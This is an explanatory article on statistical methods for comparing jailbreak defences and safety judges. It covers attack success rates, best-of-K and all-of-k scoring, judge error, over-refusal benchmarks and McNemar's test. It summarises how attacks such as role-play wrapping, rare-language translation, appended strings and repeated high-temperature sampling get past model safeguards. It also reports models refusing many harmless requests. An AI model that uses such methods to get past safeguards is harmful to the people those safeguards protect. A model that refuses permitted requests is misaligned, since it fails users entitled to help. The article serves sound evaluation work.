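# Comparing defences and judges in language model safety evaluations: significance tests, settings checks and judge error

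## What is measured when two defences are compared

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers train most of these models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add further protection: a filter on inputs or outputs, standing instructions (a system prompt), a second "guard" model that screens the traffic, or a wrapper that limits what an AI agent can do. The word "defence" covers all of these, including the training. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a defence. Researchers compare defences by attacking each one and reporting its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that end in a harmful output. They treat the defence with the lower rate as the better one, which is fair only if nothing except the defences caused the difference.

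### From a harmful request to a percentage

Most current evaluations follow a procedure that two test sets established in 2024. Before then, researchers who built automated attacks mostly scored them in their own way. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier work and judged that the published results were essentially not comparable.

Their own evaluation starts from a list of 510 behaviours. A behaviour is a harmful request before any attack wording is added, such as a request to write a program that secretly records keystrokes. The team summarised the acceptable-use policies of four AI developers, then wrote by hand requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They dropped or altered requests that many people make for good reasons, such as asking for encryption code, which programmers need as well as extortionists. Of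 the 510 behaviours, 400 are text only and 110 come with an image. People who build attacks or defences may tune them on 100 of the behaviours, and the other 410 are reserved for the test.

An attack method then turns each behaviour into one or more prompts. It may wrap the request in a role-play, translate it into a language the model rarely saw in training, or append a string of odd characters that an automated search has found to work. The defended model answers each prompt. Finally a judge, which can be a person, a keyword rule, a trained classifier or another language model, marks each output 1 for harmful or 0 for not. The average of those marks is the ASR:

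ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here xᵢ is one of the N prompts made from behaviour y, f(xᵢ) is the model's output, and c is the judge's mark. This is a one-shot rate because it uses one output per prompt. Some studies draw several outputs per prompt and count the attack as successful if any is harmful (best-of-K scoring), which can make the same defence look much weaker.

Evaluators must also decide which outputs count as harmful. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model carried out the behaviour or clearly tried to, so a keylogger that does not run still counts. They wanted to measure the safeguards separately from the model's skill. An evaluator who cares about real-world damage might reasonably count only outputs that work, and would get lower attack success rates.

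The other 2024 test set, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), is smaller. It contains 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. Of these behaviours, 55 are new and the rest come from existing collections. *JailbreakBench* also sets the conditions under which the models answer. Outputs are limited to 150 tokens (word fragments) by default, and the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, is set to zero.

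This outline was still in use in October 2026, when the industry consortium MLCommons released a benchmark with 264 starting prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes sending these prompts to eight models twice, once unchanged and once rewritten as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with the original prompts to 18.65% with the jailbreaks.

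### Harmless requests

The ASR does not penalise a model for refusing everything. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Evaluators therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which is how often models or their defences refuse or block harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (2024) sets out the usual definition, under which a model over-refuses when it declines to help although a safe and plausible answer exists. An example is refusing to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for. *XSTest* (2023), an earlier test suite, consists of safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Its results suggest that models refuse these requests because they react too strongly to particular words.

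JailbreakBench includes the check in its test set. Each of its 100 harmful behaviours has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, a request for a business model for a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A filter that blocks all talk of charity fraud would stop both, and its error would show up as a refusal of the harmless request. With no added defence, the model Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Llama-2 refused more than 60%. Chao and colleagues flag any defence or model that refuses over 90%, a lenient threshold, and present the exercise as a quick sanity check. They also concede that some of the "harmless" requests are borderline, and that developers might disagree about whether a model should answer them.

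Comparing defences by ASR alone can miss large differences in how often they make a model refuse harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of safety training on the same model, an established method that uses thousands of harmful prompts and the paper's own method, which uses 66 statements about personality. HarmBench attacks had comparable success rates against both. On harmless prompts chosen to look toxic, the undefended model already refused 53%, compared with 66% after training with the new method and 99% with the established one.

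Readers also cannot estimate a model's over-refusal rate from its attack success rate (ASR), or the reverse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, reports over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% and almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the models complied with harmful requests. With only 21 models, the result is also compatible with a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, but it rules out a close link. Yet 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys relied on ASR alone, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research. Some developers publish both measures. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones.

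### An 8-point gap

An invented example makes the problem concrete. Defences A and B face the same 200 attack prompts, made from 40 harmful requests in 5 attack wordings each. The judge marks 30% of A's outputs as harmful (60 of 200) and 22% of B's (44 of 200). Both figures are one-shot ASRs counted over prompts. B is ahead by 8 points, or 16 outputs. (All of these numbers are made up.)

Such a gap may arise because B is the better defence, but it could have at least four other causes, even if B refuses no more harmless requests than A does.

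**The choice of prompts.** Evaluators use these 200 prompts to learn about a wider range of attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare this to a clinical trial, where the survival rate among the patients in the study matters because of what it suggests about patients in general. The quantity of interest, which statisticians call the estimand, is the chance that an attack succeeds across the whole range of attacks the evaluator has in mind. The ASR is an estimate of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly treats the questions in language model tests as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. A different draw of 40 requests might have suited A better. The assumption of a random draw is convenient but not literally true, since people usually write or pick test behaviours by hand, so any conclusion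 applies only to requests of a similar kind.

**Randomness in the outputs.** At any temperature above zero, a model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested a Llama 2 model on 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. In the main benchmark, a model judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the responses were incoherent or off-topic, so the 50% may be too high, but a single run gives an incomplete picture of a defence.

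Temperature, output length, filter thresholds and the number of tries an attacker gets all affect the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the number of tokens the model generates could shift ASR by up to 30% under the keyword-style scoring then in use. The ranking of two defences might therefore change with output length.

**Judge error.** Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each produce harmful output exactly half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The expected ASRs are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harm in one system's outputs and raises more false alarms over the other's. This 14-point gap reflects no difference in safety, yet it is nearly twice the gap between A and B. Real judges can disagree by far more than 14 points. For attacks that translate requests into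 rarely used languages, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average ASR of 96.0% with a keyword rule and 2.7% with a model judge. When they read 50 selected responses from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so those responses contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful help.

A significance test addresses the choice of prompts. It addresses randomness in the outputs separately only if the evaluator samples each prompt more than once. Miller shows why by splitting the variance of an average score over n unrelated prompts into two parts:

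variance of the average = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt) / n

With one output per prompt, the margin of error includes both parts, but the evaluator cannot separate them or tell how much of the gap would vanish on a rerun of the same prompts. With K outputs per prompt, the within-prompt part shrinks to 1/K of its size and the evaluator can estimate it. Setting the temperature to zero removes this part, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise, because the model may then behave differently from the one people use.

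The significance test does not account for settings or judge error. If the judge scores A's outputs more harshly than B's, using two thousand prompts will make the estimated difference more precise but will not remove the bias.

### Intervals, p-values and power

Three statistical ideas help in judging whether a gap like this one is real, and a rough calculation on the invented numbers illustrates them. The calculation treats the 200 prompts as unrelated to one another and the results for A and B as two separate samples. The standard error of a rate is its typical distance from the true value through chance alone, and is calculated as √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error is 3.2 percentage points for A, 2.9 for B and 4.4 for the difference between them.

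A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from about −0.6 to 16.6 points, so the data are compatible with B being anywhere from about 0.6 points worse than A to 16.6 points better. Over many valid uses of this method, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. It is a misreading to say that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes that misreading in its list of 25.

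A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two defences were equally good and every other assumption behind the calculation held. For A and B it is about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This does not mean that there is a 7% chance that the defences are equally good, or that luck produced the gap. The other assumptions are important in this field because a judge whose errors favour one defence can produce a tiny p-value for two identical defences. Whether a p-value falls above or below 0.05 should not matter much either. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, which the American Statistical Association issued in 2016, warn against basing conclusions or decisions on a threshold alone. They add that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect, so it is a good idea to report the interval as well.

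Power is the probability, calculated before the experiment, that the test will reach significance if a difference of a stated size really exists. If B's true advantage is 8 points, then on the same rough assumptions an evaluation with 200 prompts would detect it only about 45% of the time. When a test with 90% power finds no significant difference, the probability that it has missed a real one is not necessarily 10%.

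The rough calculation is also wrong for this example in two ways. A and B answered the same prompts, and comparing them prompt by prompt usually narrows the interval. The 200 prompts come from only 40 requests, and a defence that fails on one wording of a request will often fail on the others, which usually widens the interval. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

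## Deciding which success rates can be compared

The interval for defences A and B assumes that 30% and 22% measure the same kind of quantity, which a significance test does not check. If the evaluator had drawn five outputs per prompt from A and only one from B, the calculation would still produce a p-value. Evaluators therefore need to decide what they are counting, and under what conditions, before they run any test. One set of stored outputs can yield several different success rates, and afterwards it is easy to choose the one that favours the preferred defence.

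### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the estimand, the chance of success behind a measured rate, has no definite meaning until the evaluator has specified:

- success criteria, which state what kinds of output count as harmful in answer to a given request;
- a distribution of behaviours, meaning the range of harmful requests that the conclusion should cover;
- conditions, such as what the attacker knows, may change and can afford.

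The evaluator also needs a rule for turning the outputs for one behaviour into a single verdict. With one output per behaviour, the estimand is

α = P(s(f(x)) = 1)

Here x is a prompt made from a randomly drawn behaviour, f(x) is the defended model's output, and s equals 1 if the output really meets the success criteria. The judge's mark is an estimate of s. If the evaluator counts success in any of K outputs, the estimand becomes the probability that s equals 1 for at least one of them. Papers call both quantities the attack success rate.

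On this account, two rates can be compared if their estimands are comparable (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its estimand accurately (measurement validity). A clinical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, and recruiting more patients would not fix that.

Validity can fail because of judge error, which a later section covers, or because of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" requests about political activities from an earlier study by Junjie Chu and colleagues. They judged that, under OpenAI's usage policy, complying would be a clear violation for one request, borderline for seven and clearly acceptable for two. Many of the requests asked only whether the model "can" do something. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

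The success rates of A and B may not be comparable even when the evaluator tests both defences with an identical procedure. If B's developers had trained it on the 40 behaviours that the evaluator uses, B's rate would no longer estimate how it handles unfamiliar requests.

### 392 outputs against one

The paper's main example comes from 2023 work by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. Their attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's text generation settings. They reported a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for an established attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request.

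Chouldechova and colleagues traced how the study got each number. For the new attack, Huang's team used 49 configurations of the settings and drew 8 outputs from each, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking output, and the judge marked that one. Letting the judge search all the outputs changed the result only modestly, so the 0.89 is in effect the share of requests for which at least one of the 392 outputs was harmful. For the older attack, the team ran 500 search steps, took the final string and generated a single output.

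Simple probability shows how much this matters. Suppose that each output for a given request has probability p of being harmful, independently of the others. One output is harmless with probability 1 − p, and K outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one harmful output is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, it has about a 98% chance of counting as a success under the 392-output rule (1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98), but only a 1% chance under the single-output rule. We therefore cannot tell from the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison in which the older attack also gets 392 tries, using strings produced during its search.

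The formula is exact only for independent attempts with a fixed p. Many attacks revise each prompt based on the last answer, so their success rate can grow faster or more slowly than the formula implies.

### Why extra attempts can change the ranking

Extra attempts raise some defences' rates more than others, depending on how the risk is spread over the prompts. In the invented example, suppose that A fails every time on the same 30% of prompts and never on the rest, while B has a 22% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt. With one output per prompt, B looks better, at 22% against 30%. With five, A's rate is still 30%, but B's rises to 1 − 0.78^5, or 71%. A reader cannot predict this from the one-shot rates alone, because a one-shot rate of 22% is compatible with any best-of-5 rate from 22% to 71%.

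Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect when they repeated Huang's experiment. They used the same 100 requests and 49 configurations but drew 49 outputs per request from each configuration, so they could estimate each request's success probability. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, above the original maximum of 1.0. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 in almost every configuration and moved only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries. The smaller 7B version fitted this explanation less well, since its one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

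The same problem affects baselines. Chu's study compared 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 attempts, against unmodified requests with a single attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat reached 0.83. The best jailbreak in Chu's study scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, and the list of requests includes the doubtful political ones. Still, much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

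### Giving both defences the same attacker

The gap between two defences depends on how many attempts are allowed, even when both get the same number. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of defences under explicit fairness rules. Each attack in a group gets the same number of queries to the model and keeps that number when a defence is added. An attack with several variants divides its queries among them. As a baseline, they also sent the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench unmodified at each query budget. The table gives the percentage of requests with at least one success for four of the six models, all older ones.

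| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | 46 | 7 | 5 |
| 15 | 83 | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| 36 | 94 | 63 | 8 | 6 |
| 80 | 98 | 67 | 11 | 9 |

Vicuna's success rate exceeds GPT-3.5's by 12 points at 5 attempts and by 31 points at 80. The order of the four models never changes, but any claim about how much safer one is than another has to state the number of attempts.

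In other cases the order changes. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request over several rounds with one that sets it inside a science-fiction story. They first allowed five separate rewriting searches of up to five rounds each but only one response to the story, and the success rates were 64% for rewriting and 32% for the story. When they allowed one rewriting search and five responses to the story, the rates were 16% for rewriting and 66% for the story. This changed both the number of responses and the way the search explored, so the effect can't be attributed to either alone. The team claims no statistical significance, since it used 50 requests and did not repeat the full experiment. It also notes that equal numbers of responses do not mean equal effort, because some attacks make heavy use of helper models or calculations before they send a prompt.

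The attacker's knowledge should also be the same for A and B. Luo and Han assume an attacker who controls only the user's message, sends one message at a time and cannot see inside the model. If an evaluator let the attacker read A's system prompt but kept B's secret, a lower rate for B might be due to the secrecy alone.

Output length is a less obvious condition to match. A low cap can cut off an answer before the harmful part, so a defence that makes the model open with a long caution might look better than it is. Luo and Han allow 2,048 tokens, or 4,096 for reasoning models, to avoid such cuts. Mazeika and colleagues found that success rates fell as outputs grew longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge error explains the fall, since extra text at the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless. Using the same cap for both defences removes one source of difference, though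 the defences may still produce answers of different lengths.

### Attacks rebuilt for each defence

So far A and B have faced the same 200 prompts. A determined attacker would study each defence and write new prompts for it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on fooling image classifiers, calls an attack adaptive if the adversary knows how the defence works and constructs the attack after the defence is fully specified. If the developers change the defence, the attacker has to construct a new attack for the new version. Many published evaluations of defences still use fixed attacks, which often fail to reflect how a well-resourced attacker would adapt, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

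When the evaluator rebuilds the attacks for each defence, A and B face different prompts, so the evaluator can no longer compare them prompt by prompt. Both attacks still start from the same behaviours, so the evaluator can check, for each behaviour, whether the attacker got past A and whether the attacker got past B. In the invented example, this leaves 40 pairs instead of 200. If the rates stayed at 30% and 22%, the rough standard error of the gap would grow from 4.4 points to 9.8.

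The rates would probably change if they were calculated over behaviours instead of prompts. A's 60 harmful outputs could come from as few as 12 behaviours, if all five wordings worked on each, or from all 40. If one successful wording is enough to count a behaviour as breached, A's rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. B's 44 harmful outputs could come from 9 to 40 behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues count by behaviour for HarmBench and treat rewordings as part of the attack. An evaluator might instead report the success rate of whichever single wording works best across all behaviours. Published work has used the label "Top-1" for both approaches.

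Fixed and rebuilt attacks also measure different things. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) distinguishes three tests for systems that combine several defences. Sending the same prompt to two defences shows whether they fail on the same input. Tailoring the prompts to each defence shows whether an attacker can elicit the same behaviours despite either one. Attacking the combined system shows the risk its operator would face. None of these results can be inferred from the others. For example, a prompt written to pass a filter against odd-looking text will read fluently, but fluency does not help it past a guard model that classifies meaning.

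Their study also measured how much luck affects such attacks. The team ran the same automated search more than once against a model with no defence, using 100 behaviours. Across the behaviours, the correlation between the results of two runs was only 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The attack succeeded on about 74% of behaviours, so this implies that two runs disagree on roughly 15 of the 100. When a rebuilt attack beats defence A but not defence B on some behaviour, the search may have been lucky against A. Repeating the search several times against each defence helps to separate luck from a real difference.

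### Counting only attacks that succeed every time

Best-of-K scoring counts a single success as a breach. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, propose the opposite rule, which counts a jailbreak prompt as successful only if all k evaluations give a harmful verdict. If the evaluations are independent and each has probability p of a harmful verdict, the prompt counts as successful with probability p^k. This rule is so strict that, with ten evaluations, a prompt that works nine times in ten counts as successful only 35% of the time.

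The team tested four attacks on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Moving from one evaluation to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in every configuration, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

These figures are weaker evidence about the attacks than they seem. The repeated evaluations are calls to the judge, and the drop disappeared entirely when the judge's temperature was zero and it gave the same verdict each time. The experiment therefore measured how often the judge's verdict changes between calls. To test whether a defence fails reliably, an evaluator would have to sample new outputs from the model and require all of them to be harmful. The paper applies a similar rule when generating attacks, accepting a prompt only after it has succeeded several times. The size of the test is also unclear, since the paper mentions 10 prompts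 in one passage and 1,000 in another.

In the earlier invented example, B would look much safer than A under an all-of-k rule with fresh outputs. A always fails on the same 30% of prompts, so it would still score 30% on all-of-5. B fails 22% of the time on every prompt, so it would score 0.22^5, or about 0.05%. B would therefore lead by 8 points on one output and by 30 points on all-of-5, but A would lead by 41 points on best-of-5.

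### Worst-case risk or typical reliability

The choice between these rules should depend on the harm. Best-of-K suits harms where one leaked answer does lasting damage, because an attacker can automate thousands of attempts and may need only one good answer. A defence that refuses dangerous instructions 99 times in 100 gives little protection against someone who can ask 400 times.

For large K, however, the success rate approaches 100% for almost any model with some randomness, so differences between defences disappear. The judge's false alarms also accumulate, because one wrong verdict among hundreds is enough to record a breach. A very large K may also be unrealistic for a service that charges for queries or bans users who keep sending suspicious ones. Luo and Han limit the number of queries because of cost and the risk of detection.

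All-of-k scoring is useful for measuring how reliably jailbreak prompts work. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that a prompt that works reliably is more dangerous than one that worked once by chance, and reliability does matter when people share a prompt or build it into a tool. However, a low all-of-k rate is weak evidence that a defence is safe, since a defence that fails half the time on every prompt would score about 0.1% with k = 10.

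One-shot scoring lies between the two and estimates the share of attack attempts that end in harm. It is the natural choice when harm grows with the number of bad outputs, as with abusive messages sent in bulk. For most comparisons of defences, it is sensible to choose one rule and budget in advance for the main result and report the others beside it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, which would show whether the ranking of A and B changes.

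### Estimating best-of-K from fewer attempts

Drawing such a curve up to 1,000 attempts would take 200,000 outputs per defence in the invented example. Some of this cost is avoidable. If an evaluator draws n outputs for a prompt and c of them are harmful, the best-of-K rate for any K up to n is the share of possible groups of K outputs that contain at least one harmful one:

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

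C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K outputs from n. If 1 of 10 outputs is harmful, the estimate for K = 5 is 50%, because half of all groups of five contain the harmful output.

The method works only for K ≤ n. Estimating the risk at larger K by putting the observed share c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^K gives an underestimate when K is much larger than n. For example, a request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt will show no success in 100 attempts about 61% of the time. The formula then gives a zero chance of success for any K, although the request would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts.

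Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by modelling all the requests together. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β (this α is unrelated to the estimand above). They fit the curve to the number of successes for each request. The model implies that the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to K^(−α), which gives a prediction from the rate measured at n attempts:

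rate at K ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/K)^α

Two defences with equal success rates at the measured budget can differ at a larger one. In an invented example, both defences have a success rate of 60% after 100 attempts, but α is 0.2 for one and 0.4 for the other. The predicted rates after 1,000 attempts are 75% and 84%.

The team checked its predictions on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. The method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, and was off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. The method's largest error was about 6 points. The experiments produced another reversal, in which an attack with a lower success rate than another after one attempt had the higher rate by 15 attempts.

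A 6-point error is nearly as large as the gap between A and B, so the method works better for judging the scale of a risk than for separating two similar defences. The parameters also apply to only one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so the evaluator has to refit them for each defence. A beta distribution gives every request some chance of success. If a defence blocks certain requests completely, the method will still predict that attacks on them eventually succeed, and it will overstate the risk at very large budgets.

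## Testing two defences on the same prompts

When A and B answer the same prompts under the same conditions, the evaluator can compare their results prompt by prompt. This paired comparison takes into account whether the defences fail on the same prompts, which the two success rates don't show. In the invented example, it lowers the p-value from about 0.07 to about 0.007 without any new data.

### Four possible outcomes

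A defence fails on a prompt if the judge marks its output as harmful, and holds otherwise, so each of the 200 prompts ends in one of four ways. The invented counts are:

| | B fails | B holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| A holds | 8 | 132 | 140 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The totals give the rates of 30% and 22%. A reader cannot work out the four counts in the middle from those rates alone, so evaluators need to keep the judge's mark for every prompt under each defence.

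On 168 prompts the two defences had the same result. These prompts have no effect on the gap, because the 36 shared failures add the same amount to both rates:

(36 + 24)/200 − (36 + 8)/200 = (24 − 8)/200 = 8 points

All the evidence about which defence is better therefore comes from the other 32 prompts, where one defence failed and the other held. Statisticians call these discordant pairs. A alone failed on 24 of them and B alone failed on 8. In formulas, these two counts are usually written as b and c.

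### Tossing a fair coin

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, compares b with c. If the defences are equally likely to fail, a prompt on which only one fails is as likely to be a failure of A as of B. Each discordant pair is then like a fair coin toss, and the evaluator can calculate the probability that 32 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 8.

The probability of exactly k heads in m tosses is C(m, k)/2^m, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses from m. Adding this up for k = 0 to 8 gives

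(1 + 32 + 496 + … + 10,518,300) / 2^32 = 15,033,173 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.0035

The probability that B would account for 8 or fewer of the 32 failures by chance is 0.0035. The two-sided test doubles this to 0.007 because an equally uneven split in A's favour would have been just as surprising.

The earlier figure of 0.07 allowed for A getting harder prompts by chance. The paired test doesn't need to allow for this, because both defences got the same prompts.

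Rerunning an unprotected model provides a real example of the coin toss. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied how much guard models contribute to the refusals of the systems they protect. One defence in the study does nothing when a prompt contains only text, so the team had in effect sent the same 100 prompts to the same unprotected model twice. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the verdict changed on 28 prompts, even at temperature zero. The attack success rate moved by only 2 points, so the changes must have split 15 to 13, which gives a p-value of 0.85 on the exact test. Even a large number of discordant pairs is therefore evidence that one defence is safer only if most of them favour that defence.

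The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but the 200 prompts come from only 40 requests, so the p-value of 0.007 is probably too small. The next section covers this problem.

Evaluators can test over-refusal in the same way, by sending both defences the same harmless prompts and comparing the number that only A refuses with the number that only B refuses. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to three or more defences run on the same prompts.

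### The size of the difference

McNemar's test does not measure the size of a difference. Suppose A and B had faced 2,000 prompts and again disagreed on 32, split 24 to 8. The p-value would still be 0.007, but B's lead would be 0.8 percentage points instead of 8.

To calculate a confidence interval for the difference, give each prompt a score of +1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails and 0 if they have the same result. The average score is (b − c)/n, which is the gap between the two rates. The average of the squared scores is (b + c)/n, because each discordant pair contributes 1 and every other prompt contributes 0. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

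SE = √((b + c) − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(32 − 256/200) / 200 ≈ 0.0277

The 95% interval is 8 points plus or minus 1.96 × 2.77, or about 2.6 to 13.4 points. The unpaired interval ran from −0.6 to 16.6 points. B's lead might still be small, but the data no longer fit well with the two defences being equally effective.

### How much pairing helps

The gain in precision depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores, as Miller shows with this formula:

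SE² of the difference = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation

If the scores are uncorrelated, the last term is zero and pairing makes no difference. If the two sets of scores have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a share equal to the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves that variance. Miller's worked example for this case gives a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half. For A and B the correlation is 0.60, so pairing removes about 60% of the variance. An evaluator using separate prompts for each defence would need about 500 prompts per defence to match the precision of the 200 shared ones.

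The next table keeps the success rates at 30% and 22% and changes only how far the failures overlap. All the counts are invented.

| Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Correlation | Standard error (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 16 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.9 | 0.00003 |
| 36 | 24 | 8 | 0.60 | 2.8 | 0.007 |
| 13 | 47 | 31 | −0.01 | 4.4 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 60 | 44 | −0.35 | 5.1 | 0.14 |

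The same two published rates could reflect very strong evidence for B or rather weak evidence. When the defences never fail on the same prompt, the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one (4.4 points). The paired figure is then the right one, and the unpaired interval is too narrow.

Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even for unrelated models, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. The same is probably true of most pairs of defences, but it is less certain for two that work in very different ways, since each may stop the attacks that the other lets through.

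Randomness in the outputs also weakens the correlation. If a prompt has a 50% chance of getting past each of two identical defences, a single output from each will give different results half the time. Averaging several outputs per prompt reduces this effect. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation when comparing models.

### Exact, approximate and mid-p versions

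Statistical software offers several versions of McNemar's test. The approximate version replaces the coin calculation with a single formula:

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 16²/32 = 8

This value corresponds to a p-value of 0.005 in the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The test approximates the distribution of coin-toss counts with a smooth curve, so it becomes unreliable when there are few discordant pairs. Common rules of thumb set the minimum at 20 or 25. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares text classifiers, uses 20. With no discordant pairs, the formula divides zero by zero.

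A large number of prompts does not solve this problem if the defences rarely disagree. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives an example in which doctors recorded how 161 cancer patients responded to treatment before and after a further round of therapy. Only 22 patients changed status, 16 in one direction and 6 in the other. The approximate test gives a p-value of 0.033 and the exact test gives 0.053, so only the approximate test finds a significant difference at the usual 0.05 cut-off.

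Fagerland and colleagues argue that the exact test, traditionally recommended when numbers are small, is too cautious because the split between discordant pairs can only change in whole steps. With 8 discordant pairs, a 7–1 split has an exact p-value of 0.070 and an 8–0 split has one of 0.008, so an evaluator with a cut-off of 0.05 can declare a difference only at 8–0. If the defences are equally good, that happens less than 1% of the time, well below the 5% that the cut-off permits. As a result, evaluators miss more real differences than they would with a less cautious test.

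The mid-p version is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed split. For a 7–1 split it gives 0.039 instead of 0.070. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the versions' false alarm rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference, using a cut-off of 5%. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%. The approximate test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but was never higher than 5.37%. The exact test's rate was usually below 3%.

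Fagerland and colleagues also found that, to detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average, compared with 43 for the mid-p test and 42 for the approximate test. They recommend the mid-p test for general use and advise against ever reporting the exact version described here.

The choice of version hardly matters for A and B, since the mid-p and approximate versions both give about 0.005 and the exact version gives 0.007. It matters for borderline results, and making it in advance prevents an evaluator from trying every version and picking the one that suits. The exact test is still defensible because it guarantees that the false alarm rate stays within the chosen limit, as long as the pairs are independent. But its non-significant results are weaker evidence of equality, especially when there are few discordant pairs. If 5 pairs all favour B, the exact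 p-value is 2/2^5, or about 0.06, so the exact test can't reach 0.05 with fewer than 6 discordant pairs.

### Graded scores and averages over categories

McNemar's test applies only to yes-or-no marks. Some judges grade how harmful an output is, for example from 1 to 5, and some benchmarks average results over categories of harm. The difference between defences A and B on each prompt or category can then take many values.

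A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for almost any measure. In the invented example, a computer draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn prompt keeps its results for both defences, because drawing separate prompts for A and B would lose the pairing. The computer calculates the difference between A and B, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

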